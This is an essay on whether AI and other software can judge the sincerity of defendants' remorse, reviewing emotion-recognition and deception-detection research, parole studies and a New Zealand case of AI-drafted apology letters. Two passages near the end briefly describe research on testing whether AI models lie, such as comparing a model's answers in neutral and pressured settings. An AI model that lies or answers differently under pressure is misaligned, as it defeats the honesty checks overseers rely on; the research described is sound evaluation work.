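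The most encouraging result was that predictions of valence matched better when people talked about something that mattered to them. A language model scored each recording from 1 to 5 for how significant its content was to the speaker. The best match on valence reached 0.8 for the most significant monologues and was close to zero for the least significant. The same model made these predictions, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its significance scores by hand, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds, it could apply to a defendant talking about his crime, since few subjects matter more to him. Software might then be able to tell that he feels terrible, but valence would not show whether he feels that way about his victim or about going to prison.

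In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, a user study from May 2026, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues compared emotion recognition from faces and from words. Twenty people each held two conversations of about five minutes with a small humanoid robot. One program classified their facial expressions, and a GPT model analysed what they said. After each conversation, participants chose the emotion they had experienced.

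The language analysis matched participants' answers in 18 of 40 conversations (45%). That is only 10 percentage points better than a program that always answered "happiness", which would have scored 35% because participants reported happiness after 14 of the conversations. The analysis caught 12 of those 14 but recognised calmness in only two of nine conversations and attention in one of eight. It also confused the subject of a story with the speaker's mood, and tended to class people as afraid when they described an old fright that they now found funny.

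The facial program scored 23.8% after the researchers excluded emotions it could not detect, such as calmness. That appears to be 5 right out of 21, and random guessing among six emotions would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. Across all 40 conversations, the program detected disgust 14 times and anger 11 times, although most participants reported feeling happy, calm or attentive. It labelled five of the eight attentive people as disgusted. Citing Barrett's review, Dragut and colleagues explain this as a "poker face" effect, in which people concentrating on the robot looked serious and the program classified their seriousness as hostility.

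A laboratory study of twenty volunteers talking to a robot cannot establish an error rate for courts. Most of the volunteers were women, their average age was 55, and talking to a machine may have made them more serious than usual. A different facial program might have done better. But defendants at a sentencing hearing also have good reason to look serious, and the program's mistake resembles that of jurors who took a still face for coldness.

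People's own reports are not a perfect standard either, for the same reasons that make confidential interviews about remorse unreliable. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds that people may misremember a feeling, and that being asked about an emotion can change it. Some mismatches in these studies may therefore be the speaker's error, not the system's. The participants had little to gain by lying, but a defendant may gain a shorter sentence, so developers could not simply use courtroom statements of remorse as labels.

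### Why remorse is harder than sadness or anger

Few standard collections of faces or voices label remorse. Zhang and colleagues' list of expressions contains anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. When Demszky and colleagues grouped their labels into Ekman's six categories, they put remorse under sadness, along with grief, disappointment and embarrassment. A court has to tell these emotions apart, though grouping them may do no harm in analysing customer feedback.

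Remorse has its own label in the full GoEmotions list, and the program that Demszky and colleagues trained seemed to identify it more easily than most emotions. Its F1 score was 0.66 for remorse, compared with 0.49 for sadness and 0.47 for anger. This is probably because remorse has an obvious vocabulary. The word most strongly associated with it was "sorry", followed by "regret" and "apologies". One of the researchers' examples of remorse is "Guilty of doing this tbph" (to be perfectly honest), which may only be a cheerful admission of a bad habit.

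The program found 88% of the comments that raters had labelled as remorse, but only 53% of the comments it flagged had that label. Even if it had made no mistakes, it would have been detecting comments that sound remorseful to strangers, and a defendant can sound remorseful by saying sorry. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) still uses the same list of emotion labels to test models including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

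High agreement about remorse can also be misleading. In the study by Li and colleagues, human annotators agreed unanimously on whether remorse was present for 87% of posts, and no other emotion had a higher rate. Most of the posts probably had obviously nothing to do with remorse. Agreement on such posts shows little about whether annotators would agree on letters to a judge, where every writer says he is sorry.

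A larger collection would not remove the main difficulty, which is that remorse depends on what people believe about their own actions. Suppose two drivers have each injured a cyclist. One thinks it was her fault. The other blames the cyclist for swerving and is distraught because she will lose her licence. Both cry, and their voices shake. A system could score their distress perfectly and still be unable to tell which of them is remorseful.

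Sadness and anger can depend on beliefs too, but a system can classify someone as sad without working out why. It cannot identify remorse without working out the reason for the distress, because that reason is part of what makes it remorse. People can state their reasons in words, so a program that analyses transcripts has an advantage over one that analyses faces, but it would still have to determine whether the stated reason was the real one.

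Developers would also need someone to label the data. The International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions, an older collection, contains first-hand accounts of emotional events from about 3,000 people in different cultures, with guilt and shame among its seven labels. Because the labels come from the people who had the feelings, they are better evidence of felt emotion than strangers' guesses. But the contributors were describing past experiences to researchers and faced nothing like a prison sentence. If developers instead asked judges to label recordings of defendants, they would have to resolve disagreements when judges interpret a lowered gaze in opposite ways. A majority vote would give each recording a single label, but it would train the system on whichever interpretation was more popular.

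### Who gets misclassified

A system's average accuracy can hide higher error rates for particular groups. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems, Face++ and Microsoft's. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when they were smiling to a similar degree, and Microsoft's system rated them as more contemptuous. The test is eight years old, and current systems may behave differently.

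More recently, Li and colleagues found that people labelling emotions in text identified more of the emotions an author had reported if they shared the author's age group, gender and race (39% on average, compared with 35% for other labellers). The difference is small, and the researchers matched people on all three characteristics at once, so they could not tell how much of it came from race. They also had too few participants to compare particular groups. Still, the result suggests that a system trained on such labels could repeat the errors of labellers who are unlike the people it later assesses.

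All the raters who labelled the Reddit comments in GoEmotions were English speakers from India, while Reddit's users were disproportionately young men. Demszky and colleagues cite evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion in broadly similar ways, but they list the choice of raters as a possible source of bias in their data. Li and colleagues told language models each writer's age, gender and race, but this hardly improved the models' answers.

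Developers can use more varied faces. Schuhmann and colleagues generated faces from 14 ethnic backgrounds, aged 20 to 80, with equal numbers of men and women. This should help a system trained on too few older or darker-skinned faces. More variety cannot correct the labels, though, if observers interpret the same expression differently on different faces. White and Black jurors at the same trials disagreed about whether a Black defendant was cold. A system trained on the white jurors' opinions would have reproduced them, and scored well on any test that used those opinions as the right answers.

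There is even less evidence about disabled people. Dragut and colleagues accepted only participants with no known cognitive impairment or neurological disorder, and with speech clear enough for the robot. These conditions were sensible for a first test of a talking robot, but they exclude some of the people whom courts are most likely to misread. Parkinson's disease can make a face almost immobile, and some autistic people speak in a flat voice whatever they feel. If a program mistakes an attentive volunteer's serious face for disgust, there is little reason to trust it with a defendant whose face hardly moves. Measuring how often it is wrong about such defendants would require their own accounts of what they feel, which some of them would find hard to give.

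## Detecting insincerity from words

A defendant's words, unlike his face, can give reasons for his distress, but nobody has measured on a large scale how well software can tell whether he means them. The closest task researchers have measured at that scale is verbal deception detection, which sorts statements into truthful and deceptive by their wording alone.

### Twenty-five years of lie detection from text

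Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research and pooled the results of 3,653 programs. The programs' average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 54% for unaided people and 50% for guessing.

The programs learn from statements labelled true or false. Early ones counted features such as pronouns or emotion words. Many later ones use embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent what a text means, but these raised accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. Methods in which trained people score statements by hand reach 70% or 71% accuracy. Because such different approaches reach similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suspect that the maximum is 70–75%.

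After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues found that large language models were 1.2 points less accurate at detecting lies than older statistical programs. Smaller language models of an earlier type were 3.5 points more accurate than the statistical programs. The smaller models probably did better than the large ones partly because researchers often trained them on labelled lies, but mostly just asked the large ones for an answer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a large model could be if it were trained to detect lies.

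Most of the programs also had an easy test, because the test statements came from the same collection they had learned from. Only 24% were tested on an independent collection, where accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average. Some programs did much worse. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which a program that could detect lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions. This matters for remorse because a program for courts would probably have to learn from some other kind of lie, since nobody has a large collection of apologies reliably labelled sincere and insincere.

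Research on detecting insincerity from words often uses hotel reviews. About two in five reports studied fake reviews, and a quarter used the same collections of them. The genuine reviews in those collections came from a travel website, and paid online workers wrote the fakes. A program can score well on them by learning how paid workers write, which wouldn't help it tell whether a burglar's letter to a judge is sincere.

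### How researchers decide who lied

Accuracy figures depend on the ground truth behind them, and Loconte and colleagues graded the quality of that ground truth. Only 12.46% of the reports used fully verifiable statements. In a mock crime, for example, researchers send a volunteer to take a wallet from an office and then ask what he did there. Because they know what happened, they can check each sentence of his answer.

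More often (38%), researchers told people to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to do it. A volunteer might have to describe a friend she dislikes as if she liked them. The researchers cannot check whether she really dislikes the friend or whether some of her praise is true.

In another 26% of reports, researchers inferred who had lied. Some had a plausible basis, such as a court's verdict on the speaker, but others had only people's impressions. In some cases, online workers read reviews and guessed whether they were fake, so a program trained on those guesses learns what looks fake to the workers.

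The scores varied with these choices. Accuracy was 5.7 points higher when people lied on instruction than when statements could be verified, and 5.2 points lower when researchers relied on something like a verdict. For labels based on impressions, the estimate was 12.8%, which is implausible because reversing the program's answers would give 87%. Loconte and colleagues warn that nearly all these studies used material found online, so their analysis could not separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source.

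No study of remorse could have ground truth as good as the mock crime study's. The students filmed describing real wrongs were in the same position as the volunteer describing her friend, and researchers studying real defendants would have to infer whether the defendants were remorseful.

### The courtroom clips

The best-known attempt to detect lies in court shows how much can go wrong with inferred labels. Vice reported that the system was "almost 90 percent accurate" at spotting deception in 104 mock courtroom videos featuring actors. The paper, *Deception Detection in Videos* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2017), contradicts both the accuracy figure and the description of the videos.

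Wu and colleagues took their clips from a collection of 121 web videos of real court cases, leaving out 17 that had scene changes or editing. Their system analysed movement, facial expressions, voice and transcripts.

The system's score of 0.877 is an AUC, a measure of how well a program ranks clips from most to least likely to be deceptive, rather than an accuracy. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one would score about 0.5. A program can rank clips well and still make many mistakes once someone chooses a cut-off and calls everyone above it a liar. Wu and colleagues tried seven standard ways of learning from the same information, and 0.877 was the best result. The others scored between 0.78 and 0.85.

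Untrained viewers did nearly as well. Ten people watched each clip, and ranking the clips by how many of the ten thought the speaker was lying gave a score of 0.81. Transcripts were the least useful source for the system, scoring no higher than 0.66 on their own, which is a discouraging result for judging sincerity from words.

*Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the people who built the collection, explains how the clips were labelled. If a court found a defendant guilty, clips of that defendant denying the crime counted as deceptive, as did testimony in favour of a guilty suspect. Testimony that the police had verified and statements by people who had been exonerated counted as truthful. For their own study, Şen and colleagues labelled each person by the outcome of the trial, "with the assumption that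 the trial outcome is correct".

A wrongly convicted defendant who truthfully denied the crime would therefore count as a liar. Some of the collection's truthful clips come from the website of the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people. The same rule would have labelled these people's denials deceptive before they were exonerated. Such a program is trained to reproduce verdicts, which is a problem if a court uses it to help reach one.

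The labels also correlate with other differences between the clips. Many deceptive clips show defendants on trial, while many truthful ones show witnesses or people already cleared. A program could score well by learning how someone accused of murder differs from someone describing a burglary at home, without detecting lies at all. Wu and colleagues sensibly never tested their system on a person it had learned from. Otherwise it could have relied on recognising faces, since most people in the collection were always truthful or always deceptive.

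Şen and colleagues reported 83% accuracy for a system that relied partly on people to code gestures and transcribe speech, and about 73% for a fully automatic one. The data covered only 59 people, 35 of whom counted as truthful, so calling everyone truthful would have been 59% accurate. The automatic system classified roughly eight more people correctly than that approach would have.

Researchers still use the clips. *SVC 2026* (2026), which describes a competition in detecting deception, lists them among four collections for training entrants' systems. The clips last 28 seconds on average, and their labels still come from verdicts. The number of people is uncertain, since the three papers give it as 56, 58 and 59.

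### Asking a language model whether someone is lying

Researchers have tested chatbots on statements whose truth they thought they knew, and the models have often labelled far too many of them truthful. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using three differently worded instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled 91% of the reviews truthful. Its scores under the most neutral instruction imply that it caught only 10 of the 100 fakes.

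Models that reason in steps before answering labelled 59% of reviews truthful on average, compared with 71% for models that answer directly. DeepSeek was an exception, as its reasoning model labelled far more reviews truthful than its ordinary one. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model. It classified 74.5% of reviews correctly when the instruction mentioned that a review might be deceptive, and 67% when it didn't. With only 200 reviews, part of that gap could be due to chance.

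The opposite bias, towards judging people to be lying, is just as easy to produce. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one of them, according to MSUToday (2025), the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Its high accuracy on lies is misleading, because it also judged about four in five truths to be lies. The model tended to judge that students questioned about cheating were lying and that people talking about their friends were telling the truth.

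A larger experiment suggests why such biases are so unstable. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 700 statements using each of seven theories of deception. For half of the judgments, the models also received relevant passages from the research behind the theory. They were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgments, about as often as people are, and the passages did not affect their accuracy.

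However, the theories greatly affected how often the models believed people. According to one theory, honest people offer details that others could check, and models using it judged only 32% of statements truthful. According to another, people are honest by default, and models using that one judged 88% truthful. Markowitz and Levine write that the theory gave the models "a decision rule", not more information about the statement. In a court, rewording a program's instructions could therefore change how many defendants it labels insincere without making it any better at identifying them.

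A model's accuracy also depends on what people are lying about. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o labelled examples and tested it on three datasets. It correctly classified 80% of the courtroom transcripts, 75% of the hotel reviews and 56% of the statements about people the speaker liked or disliked. Asking models to explain their answers did not reliably help.

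The courtroom result may overstate GPT-4o's ability to detect deception, because the collection includes several famous trials and the model's training data probably covered some of them. In one deceptive transcript that Şen and colleagues print, a man says he had nothing to do with the disappearance of "Laci". This is apparently Laci Peterson, whose husband was convicted of her murder after a highly publicised American trial. A model could label the transcript correctly by recognising the case, without detecting anything in the man's wording.

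The statements about friends are the closest of the three to an apology, because the speakers were lying about how they felt. GPT-4o did worst on these. Gemini's best result in the 12 studies, on the same sort of statement, was only 57.7%. A smaller language model that Miah and colleagues trained on labelled examples reached 68%, so the words carried some information about what people felt, or at least about which instruction they had followed.

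### Remorse in parole hearings

The study that comes closest to automating a judgment of remorse is *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings* (Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026). It used recordings of 1,659 hearings in Kentucky and Nevada. GPT-4.1 read everything each prisoner had said, summarised it and rated the prisoner's remorse from 1 to 10.

The researchers checked the ratings in two ways. Prisoners with ratings of 9 or 10 used words and phrases associated with remorse more than seven times on average, while those rated 1 or 2 used them once at most. Five research assistants also read 40 of the transcripts and classified each prisoner as high or low in remorse. The majority classification matched the model's in 39 cases.

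That is impressive agreement about how remorseful the prisoners sounded. But the assistants had only the same transcripts as the model, so a prisoner who had rehearsed a convincing apology could have fooled both. Büschken and colleagues had no independent evidence of what the prisoners felt.

The model did make one distinction that matters to courts, between remorse and self-serving regret, such as complaints about time lost in prison. Its ratings of the two were unrelated. So a language model can distinguish talk about the speaker's own losses from talk about his victim's, but the ratings don't show which losses trouble him more, since a prisoner can learn to talk about the victim.

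Each extra point of remorse went with a rise of about four percentage points in the chance of parole, after allowing for the official risk assessment, the offence and other factors. Speaking coherently went with a slightly larger rise, of about five points. When the researchers added measures of how articulate a prisoner was, the figure for remorse fell from 4.6 to 3.7, so some of the apparent effect of remorse may have been due to speaking well. Self-serving regret also went with a higher chance of parole, although the researchers had treated it as a sign that a prisoner had not changed.

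Büschken and colleagues think such tools are best for finding patterns across many hearings, and should not replace the current procedures for deciding parole. This fits their evidence, since a model that rates how remorseful people sound could help show whether a board treats equally remorseful-sounding Black and white prisoners alike, without anyone needing to know what the prisoners felt.

Work on related emotions has the same gap between expression and feeling. In *Guilt Detection in Text*, Meque, Hussain and colleagues (2023) divided 4,622 texts from three existing emotion collections into guilt and no guilt, then trained programs that reproduced these labels with an F1 score of up to 0.72. How sincere an apology seems also depends on things other than the speaker's feelings. *The harder the words, the more sincere the 'sorry'* (Young, 2025), in the British Psychological Society's magazine,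 describes research by Shiri Lev-Ari in which people thought apologies with longer words were more sincere. A program trained on such opinions could end up giving higher scores to people with larger vocabularies.

### Why "I am sorry" is harder to check than "I was at home"

Suppose a man tells the police that he was at home when someone robbed a shop. Phone records or camera footage may show that he was elsewhere. Even if nobody can check at the time, evidence may turn up years later. Researchers can collect many such statements, find out which were false and measure how often a program classified them correctly.

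Evidence that a man was in a shop can disprove his claim that he was at home, but no comparable evidence can disprove "I am sorry". Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, in a discussion of how to test whether AI models lie, splits a lie into saying something false and knowing that it is false, and describes the first part as easy to verify and the second as harder. Proving an alibi false is nearly enough to prove it a lie, because a man who was in the shop almost certainly knows he was not at home. Neither part is easy to verify for an apology, because its truth depends on the speaker's state of mind, which he may be mistaken about himself.

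The clues that help expose false alibis may also be missing from insincere apologies. Nearly two-thirds of the reports in Loconte and colleagues' review were about fabrication, in which the liar invents something. An invented evening at home may lack detail, or contain details that nobody could check. But an insincere apology need not contain any invention. A fraudster who feels no remorse still knows what he did to his victim, so he can describe it as accurately and in as much detail as a remorseful one could.

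A sincere apology can be as vague and short as a poor alibi. "I think about her every night" offers nothing to check, and someone overwhelmed by shame may manage only a sentence. A program trained to treat vague or short statements as signs of deception would rate both apologies as less sincere.

A letter to the court may include claims that can be checked, such as that the writer has repaid £2,000 or has not had a drink since March. A false claim gives the court good reason to doubt the rest of the letter. True claims are weaker evidence of remorse, because the writer may have repaid the money or stopped drinking on his lawyer's advice.

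### What 74.4% accuracy would mean for defendants

Suppose a program could judge apologies as well as the average program judges other statements, which is a generous assumption, and that it correctly classifies 74.4% of sincere people and 74.4% of insincere ones. The table shows how many of 100 apologising defendants it would flag as insincere, to the nearest person.

| Insincere defendants among the 100 | Insincere people flagged | Sincere people flagged | Share of flagged people who are sincere |
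|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 13 | 26% |
| 30 | 22 | 18 | 45% |
| 10 | 7 | 23 | 76% |

With 30 insincere defendants, a flag is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With 10, about three-quarters of the people flagged were sincere. The program performs equally well in every row, but it flags more sincere people in the last row because there are more of them.

An insincere defendant is about 2.9 times as likely as a sincere one to be flagged (74.4 ÷ 25.6), so a flag multiplies the odds of insincerity by 2.9. If 30 in 100 defendants are insincere, a flag raises the odds from 30:70 to about 87:70, a probability of 55%. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 25.6% of defendants are insincere.

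Nobody knows what share of courtroom apologies are sincere, and the share probably differs between a hearing for shoplifting and one for murder. A judge therefore cannot work out how likely the program is to be right when it flags an apology as insincere. Two judges could agree on how accurate the program is and still draw opposite conclusions from the same flag, because one thinks most apologies are sincere and the other thinks most are not.

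Existing programs do not perform well when one type of statement is much more common than the other. Loconte and colleagues estimate that if 90% of statements were of one type, the average program would be right 83.6% of the time. A program that always gave the more common answer would be right 90% of the time.

The 74.4% figure is optimistic for apologies. Markowitz and Levine found an accuracy of 54.6% when they asked language models directly. At that rate, a program would flag about 16 of 30 insincere defendants and 32 of 70 sincere ones. Two-thirds of the people flagged would be sincere, compared with 70% of all the defendants, so the flag would be almost useless.

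Much higher accuracy would change this. If 10 defendants in 100 are insincere, the program would need to classify about 99.4% of the sincere defendants and 99.4% of the insincere ones correctly for 95% of its flags to be right.

### Whether far more capable models would overcome the limit

Language models have improved quickly, and stronger ones now exist than any in these studies. Some evidence suggests that stronger models detect deception better. When the instruction mentioned possible deception, GPT-3.5 was right 53% of the time in an earlier study, while the much newer o3 was right 74.5% of the time in the test by Barkett and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because the earlier study did not use only hotel reviews. Software has also detected faked pain that people missed, so human performance need not be the limit. Loconte and colleagues think their ceiling will persist if research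 continues as it is now, but they do not treat it as permanent. They propose building one large collection of lies in many languages and training a general model on it.

Even a better reader can only use what is in the text. Suppose 100 defendants write letters and half are sincere. Sixty of the letters, 30 sincere and 30 insincere, follow the same lawyer's advice so closely that nothing in them depends on what the writer felt. The other 40 contain clues that a perfect reader would never miss. That reader would judge all 40 correctly and, by guessing, get half of the 60 right on average, for a total of 70%. Greater intelligence would not raise the score, because the 60 letters lack the necessary information. Nobody knows how many real apologies are like the 60, but the courtroom transcripts averaged only 66 words, which leaves little room for clues.

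A model with permission to read a defendant's messages, bank records, prison phone calls and treatment notes, as well as his letter, might find that he joked about the victim the night after apologising, or that he had been sending her money for a year before the police found him. A capable model could read thousands of pages, which few judges have time to do. This is the best version of the argument for using a model, and it is partly right, because the record could expose many fakes that no letter would reveal. Sonia Scott's judge would probably have viewed her tears differently after hearing what she and her lawyer had said about them, although the law normally keeps such conversations private.

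What people say when they have nothing at stake is especially useful for detecting insincerity. In Anthropic's test for lying by AI models, researchers ask a model the same question in a neutral setting and under pressure, then look for conflicting answers. A court cannot hear a defendant again with no sentence at stake, but his old messages may be the best substitute.

Even in messages to friends and family, people choose their words for an audience. A man may sound callous to friends who would despise him for being sorry, and contrite to a mother who wants to hear it. He may also have changed since he wrote the messages. A model might find hundreds of messages from one defendant and none from another who is homeless and has no phone, and it would have to avoid treating a lack of messages as indifference.

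It is harder to find out whether the model's conclusions are right. Reading more of the record gives the model more evidence about remorse, but doesn't provide correct answers to check its conclusions against. Researchers who study deception by AI models need such answers too, even though they can run the same model thousands of times. Smith and Chughtai (2025) write that evaluating a deception detector requires "clear and unambiguous labelled examples" of honesty and deception. If the best available labels for remorse were wrong 5% of the time, a perfect program would appear to be wrong 5% of the time, and nobody could show that it had reached the 99.4% that reliable flags might require.

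A model that did well on questions with known answers might deserve some trust on others, just as we trust capable people without checking their every judgment. If it were right about 95% of mock crimes, and nearly as often about feelings people had described in confidence, that would be some reason to take its view of an apology seriously. But skill at detecting one kind of lie has often failed to carry over to another. Agreement between several capable models would not settle the matter either, since they learn from much the same text and could share a mistaken idea of what a sorry person sounds like.

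A model that reads the whole record can be useful without deciding what someone feels. If it finds a message mocking the victim, the judge can read the message and the defendant can explain it. *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026) describes people who wanted something like this. One imagined an app that would upload "all our certificates and progress" so that the parole board saw everything. Another wanted AI to arrange the material under the headings that California's board considers. If commissioners had strong evidence of change in front of them, they would have to explain a refusal more clearly.

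Participants also imagined tools that would help prisoners anticipate how a board might interpret their stories and express change in language the board recognises. Such a tool could help someone whom a board might otherwise misread because their community talks about responsibility differently. But it would also help a prisoner who had not changed at all, and if both used it, the board would learn less about either of them from their words.

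## Apologies written with AI

A New Zealand court has had to decide how to treat a defendant's use of AI to express remorse. Michae Win appeared before Judge Tom Gilbert in the Christchurch District Court in February 2026. She had pleaded guilty to arson, burglary, common assault and resisting police. The Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* describes how she set fire to clothes in the house she was renting, lay down on her bed, and got out only when the heat became unbearable. The fire destroyed the house. Seven months later she bit a police officer, who spent two months on light duties.

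Win's lawyer, Cindy Lee, told the court that her client had written letters of apology. LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one was for the judge and one for the victims, and that Gilbert thought them "nicely written". Out of curiosity, he had asked two AI tools to "draft me a letter for a judge expressing remorse for my offending". He recognised Win's letters in the results, "albeit with tweaks around the edges", according to the transcript quoted in the ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*. Win admitted that she had used AI to "help".

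Gilbert said he did not think poorly of her for that, and called AI a good tool. But he said that "simply producing a computer-generated letter does not really take me anywhere" in deciding whether remorse is genuine. Lee had asked for a 10% discount for remorse. Gilbert gave 5%, which he said "might be viewed as reasonably generous", according to Landymore, in *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop*.

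The starting point was 45 months in prison. Gilbert took off 15% for the guilty pleas, 20% for Win's background and mental health, and 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. With the 10% Lee wanted for remorse, the sentence would have been just under 25 months, so the disputed 5% was worth about ten weeks. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the AI letters, because Gilbert might not have given 10% even if Win had written them herself. She had offered to pay reparation, for instance, but a prosecutor pointed out that she had saved nothing towards it since pleading guilty almost a year earlier.

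### What the judge found out

Gilbert's experiment was a rough test of who had drafted the words. LawFuel's statement that the letters matched "almost verbatim" goes further than Gilbert's own description. Letters of remorse follow conventions that language models learned from text people wrote, so a defendant who writes a conventional letter alone may produce something similar. To know how much the resemblance proved, Gilbert would have needed to compare the AI drafts with letters he knew people had written unaided. Win's admission made this unnecessary, but another defendant might deny using AI, perhaps truthfully.

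Gilbert's request did not mention a fire, a landlord or a police officer, yet the results closely resembled the letters Win had submitted. Her letters probably contained little specific to her crimes, so they could not show that she had thought about the people she harmed.

None of this established whether Win was sorry. The Crown prosecutor, Jade Lancaster, accepted that using AI did not mean Win lacked remorse, though she thought it devalued the effort of writing a letter. If, as Gilbert suggested, the letter did not help him decide whether Win was sorry, he should have judged her remorse as if she had not sent one. But he also said that using AI "undermines the sentiments", which seems to count the letter against her.

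Giving the letter no weight is easier to defend. A defendant may ask a chatbot for help because she feels terrible but can't find the words, or because she feels nothing and can't be bothered to write. Nobody knows what percentage of each group uses AI, but if it were 60% of both, a judge could learn nothing about a defendant's remorse from the fact that she had used it.

Lee replied that some defendants cannot find the right words and have always looked for help, so nobody should blame them for using new technology to get it. Gilbert partly agreed, saying that "not all of us are as good with words as others". Lee's point is stronger for some defendants than it was for Win. A man who left school at 14 and speaks little English might tell his phone, in Samoan, that the shopkeeper he robbed now closes before dark and that he thinks of her when he passes the shop. The phone might turn this into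 two fluent paragraphs. The thoughts would still be his even though a program chose every English word, and a judge who dismissed the letter as computer-generated would be discarding good evidence.

LawFuel recommends that lawyers have clients write such letters by hand, or explain in their own words why the letter reflects what they feel. Handwriting would not help much, since anyone can copy out a chatbot's draft. Asking for an explanation would help more, because the man in the example could talk about the shopkeeper, while someone who had typed a one-line request might have little to add.

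### Why a good apology used to carry information

People valued a thoughtful apology partly because it was hard to produce without some thought. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) explains why, and what happens when a machine can do the thinking. It argues that wrongdoers want forgiveness whether or not they are sorry, so their saying "I am sorry" proves little. They need what the paper calls a *mental proof*, something they can visibly do that gives others good grounds for believing a claim about their mind.

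One way of providing it is *costly signalling*, an idea from economics and biology. An action can distinguish two kinds of people if it is worth doing for only one kind. Suppose being forgiven by a friend is worth five hours of work to anyone. A man who is sorry has already gone over what he did, so he can write a good apology in two hours. A man who is not sorry would need eight hours to work out what to write, so he doesn't bother. The friend who receives a good apology can then infer that the writer is sorry. The same reasoning works if the apology takes both men equally long but the sorry one cares more about keeping the friendship.

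The other way is a *proof of knowledge*, a concept from computer science. People can show that they know something by doing a task that would be very hard without that knowledge, as students do in exams. A good test of this kind can always be passed by someone who has the knowledge and almost never by someone who lacks it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo apply this to a standard account of apology, which requires the wrongdoer to identify who wronged whom, describe the incident in detail, recognise the harm and accept that the act broke a social norm. Doing all this well takes an understanding of what happened and how it affected the other person.

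In their view, a convincing apology must be both heartfelt and accurate about what went wrong. A heartfelt apology that misunderstands the offence leaves the victim doubting that the wrongdoer knows how to avoid hurting them again, while an accurate one that looks dashed off leaves them doubting that he cares enough to try.

A language model can weaken both kinds of proof. If it cuts the work to five minutes for everyone, both men in the example will send a good apology, and the friend can no longer tell them apart. If it only halved the work, to one hour for one man and four for the other, the friend could still tell them apart when forgiveness was worth three hours to them, but not when it was worth five. The model also weakens the proof of knowledge, because the understanding in the letter may have come from the program.

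This is a convincing account of apologies between friends, but it implies that letters to judges were weak evidence long before chatbots existed. Ten weeks of freedom is worth far more than eight hours of writing, so a remorseless defendant always had good reason to write one, or to get a lawyer's help. Effort is also weaker evidence in court because what it shows between friends is that the wrongdoer values the relationship, and a burglar usually has no relationship with his victim.

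Now that AI can write apologies, courts have mainly lost evidence that a defendant understands the harm he caused. A detailed letter about a shopkeeper's fear used to show that somebody had thought about her, and that the defendant had if he wrote it himself. Such a letter was evidence that he understood her fear, but not that he was sorry.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the loss to do the most harm to people with no other way of earning trust. Their example is a student in a country without reliable qualifications, whose thoughtful email to a professor might once have led to opportunities. The equivalent in court might be a homeless defendant whose best evidence was a sincere letter, because she had no employer to vouch for her and no savings to repay anyone.

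They add that losing a costly signal can be an improvement, because such signals put some people at a disadvantage. Letters of apology favour defendants who write well, so a poor writer might gain if judges stopped rewarding good prose. But defendants may be no better off if judges pay more attention to tears and eye contact instead.

Conversation is one possible substitute. Wojtowicz and DeDeo quote computer scientists who found that proofs are easier when the person checking them can ask questions, because the writer of a proof must otherwise answer every possible question in advance. A victim at a restorative conference can ask what the offender thought when he saw the child's bedroom, then question his answer. A chatbot could help him rehearse, but it could not predict everything she might ask. But people who freeze under questioning would do badly, even if they were very sorry.

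Acts that require a sacrifice are another kind of evidence of remorse. Szanton et al. (2025) describe reparation as a costly signal and cite research in which people thought apologies more sincere when they involved a sacrifice by the wrongdoer. Smith suggests giving credit to offenders who volunteer incriminating evidence, especially evidence that prosecutors did not know existed. A chatbot can write a moving confession, but it can't supply evidence the offender has kept hidden or face the extra charges for him. An offender who told the police everything on the first day would have nothing left to volunteer, so a court would also have to give credit for early openness.

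### How people react to AI-written apologies

Experiments support the prediction that people will distrust an apology once they know AI wrote it. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three studies in which people considered an apology after a conflict between colleagues. When the person apologising had chosen to use AI tools, participants thought the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive. Admitting to using the tools did not help. But using only one of the three available tools did not have these effects, which is encouraging for someone who needs help only with translation.

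People also seem to find companies' apologies less sincere when they are attributed to AI rather than to a human, as participants did in *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, an experiment with 464 people.

Outside experiments, recipients seldom know how a message was written. Zhu and Molnar therefore varied what participants knew about the author in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), which showed 647 Americans emails in imagined situations. One group learned that the sender had written the email, a second that AI had generated it, and a third that either was possible. A fourth group was told nothing about AI.

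Participants judged the sender much more harshly if they knew that AI had generated the email. Those told nothing about who wrote it were about as positive as those who knew a person had, even though 46% of all participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Zhu and Molnar found that even participants who were warned that AI might have been used were too generous, given how they would judge each kind of author. For example, if readers would give a human author 80 points and an AI user 40, and think each equally likely, they should give an unknown author 60.

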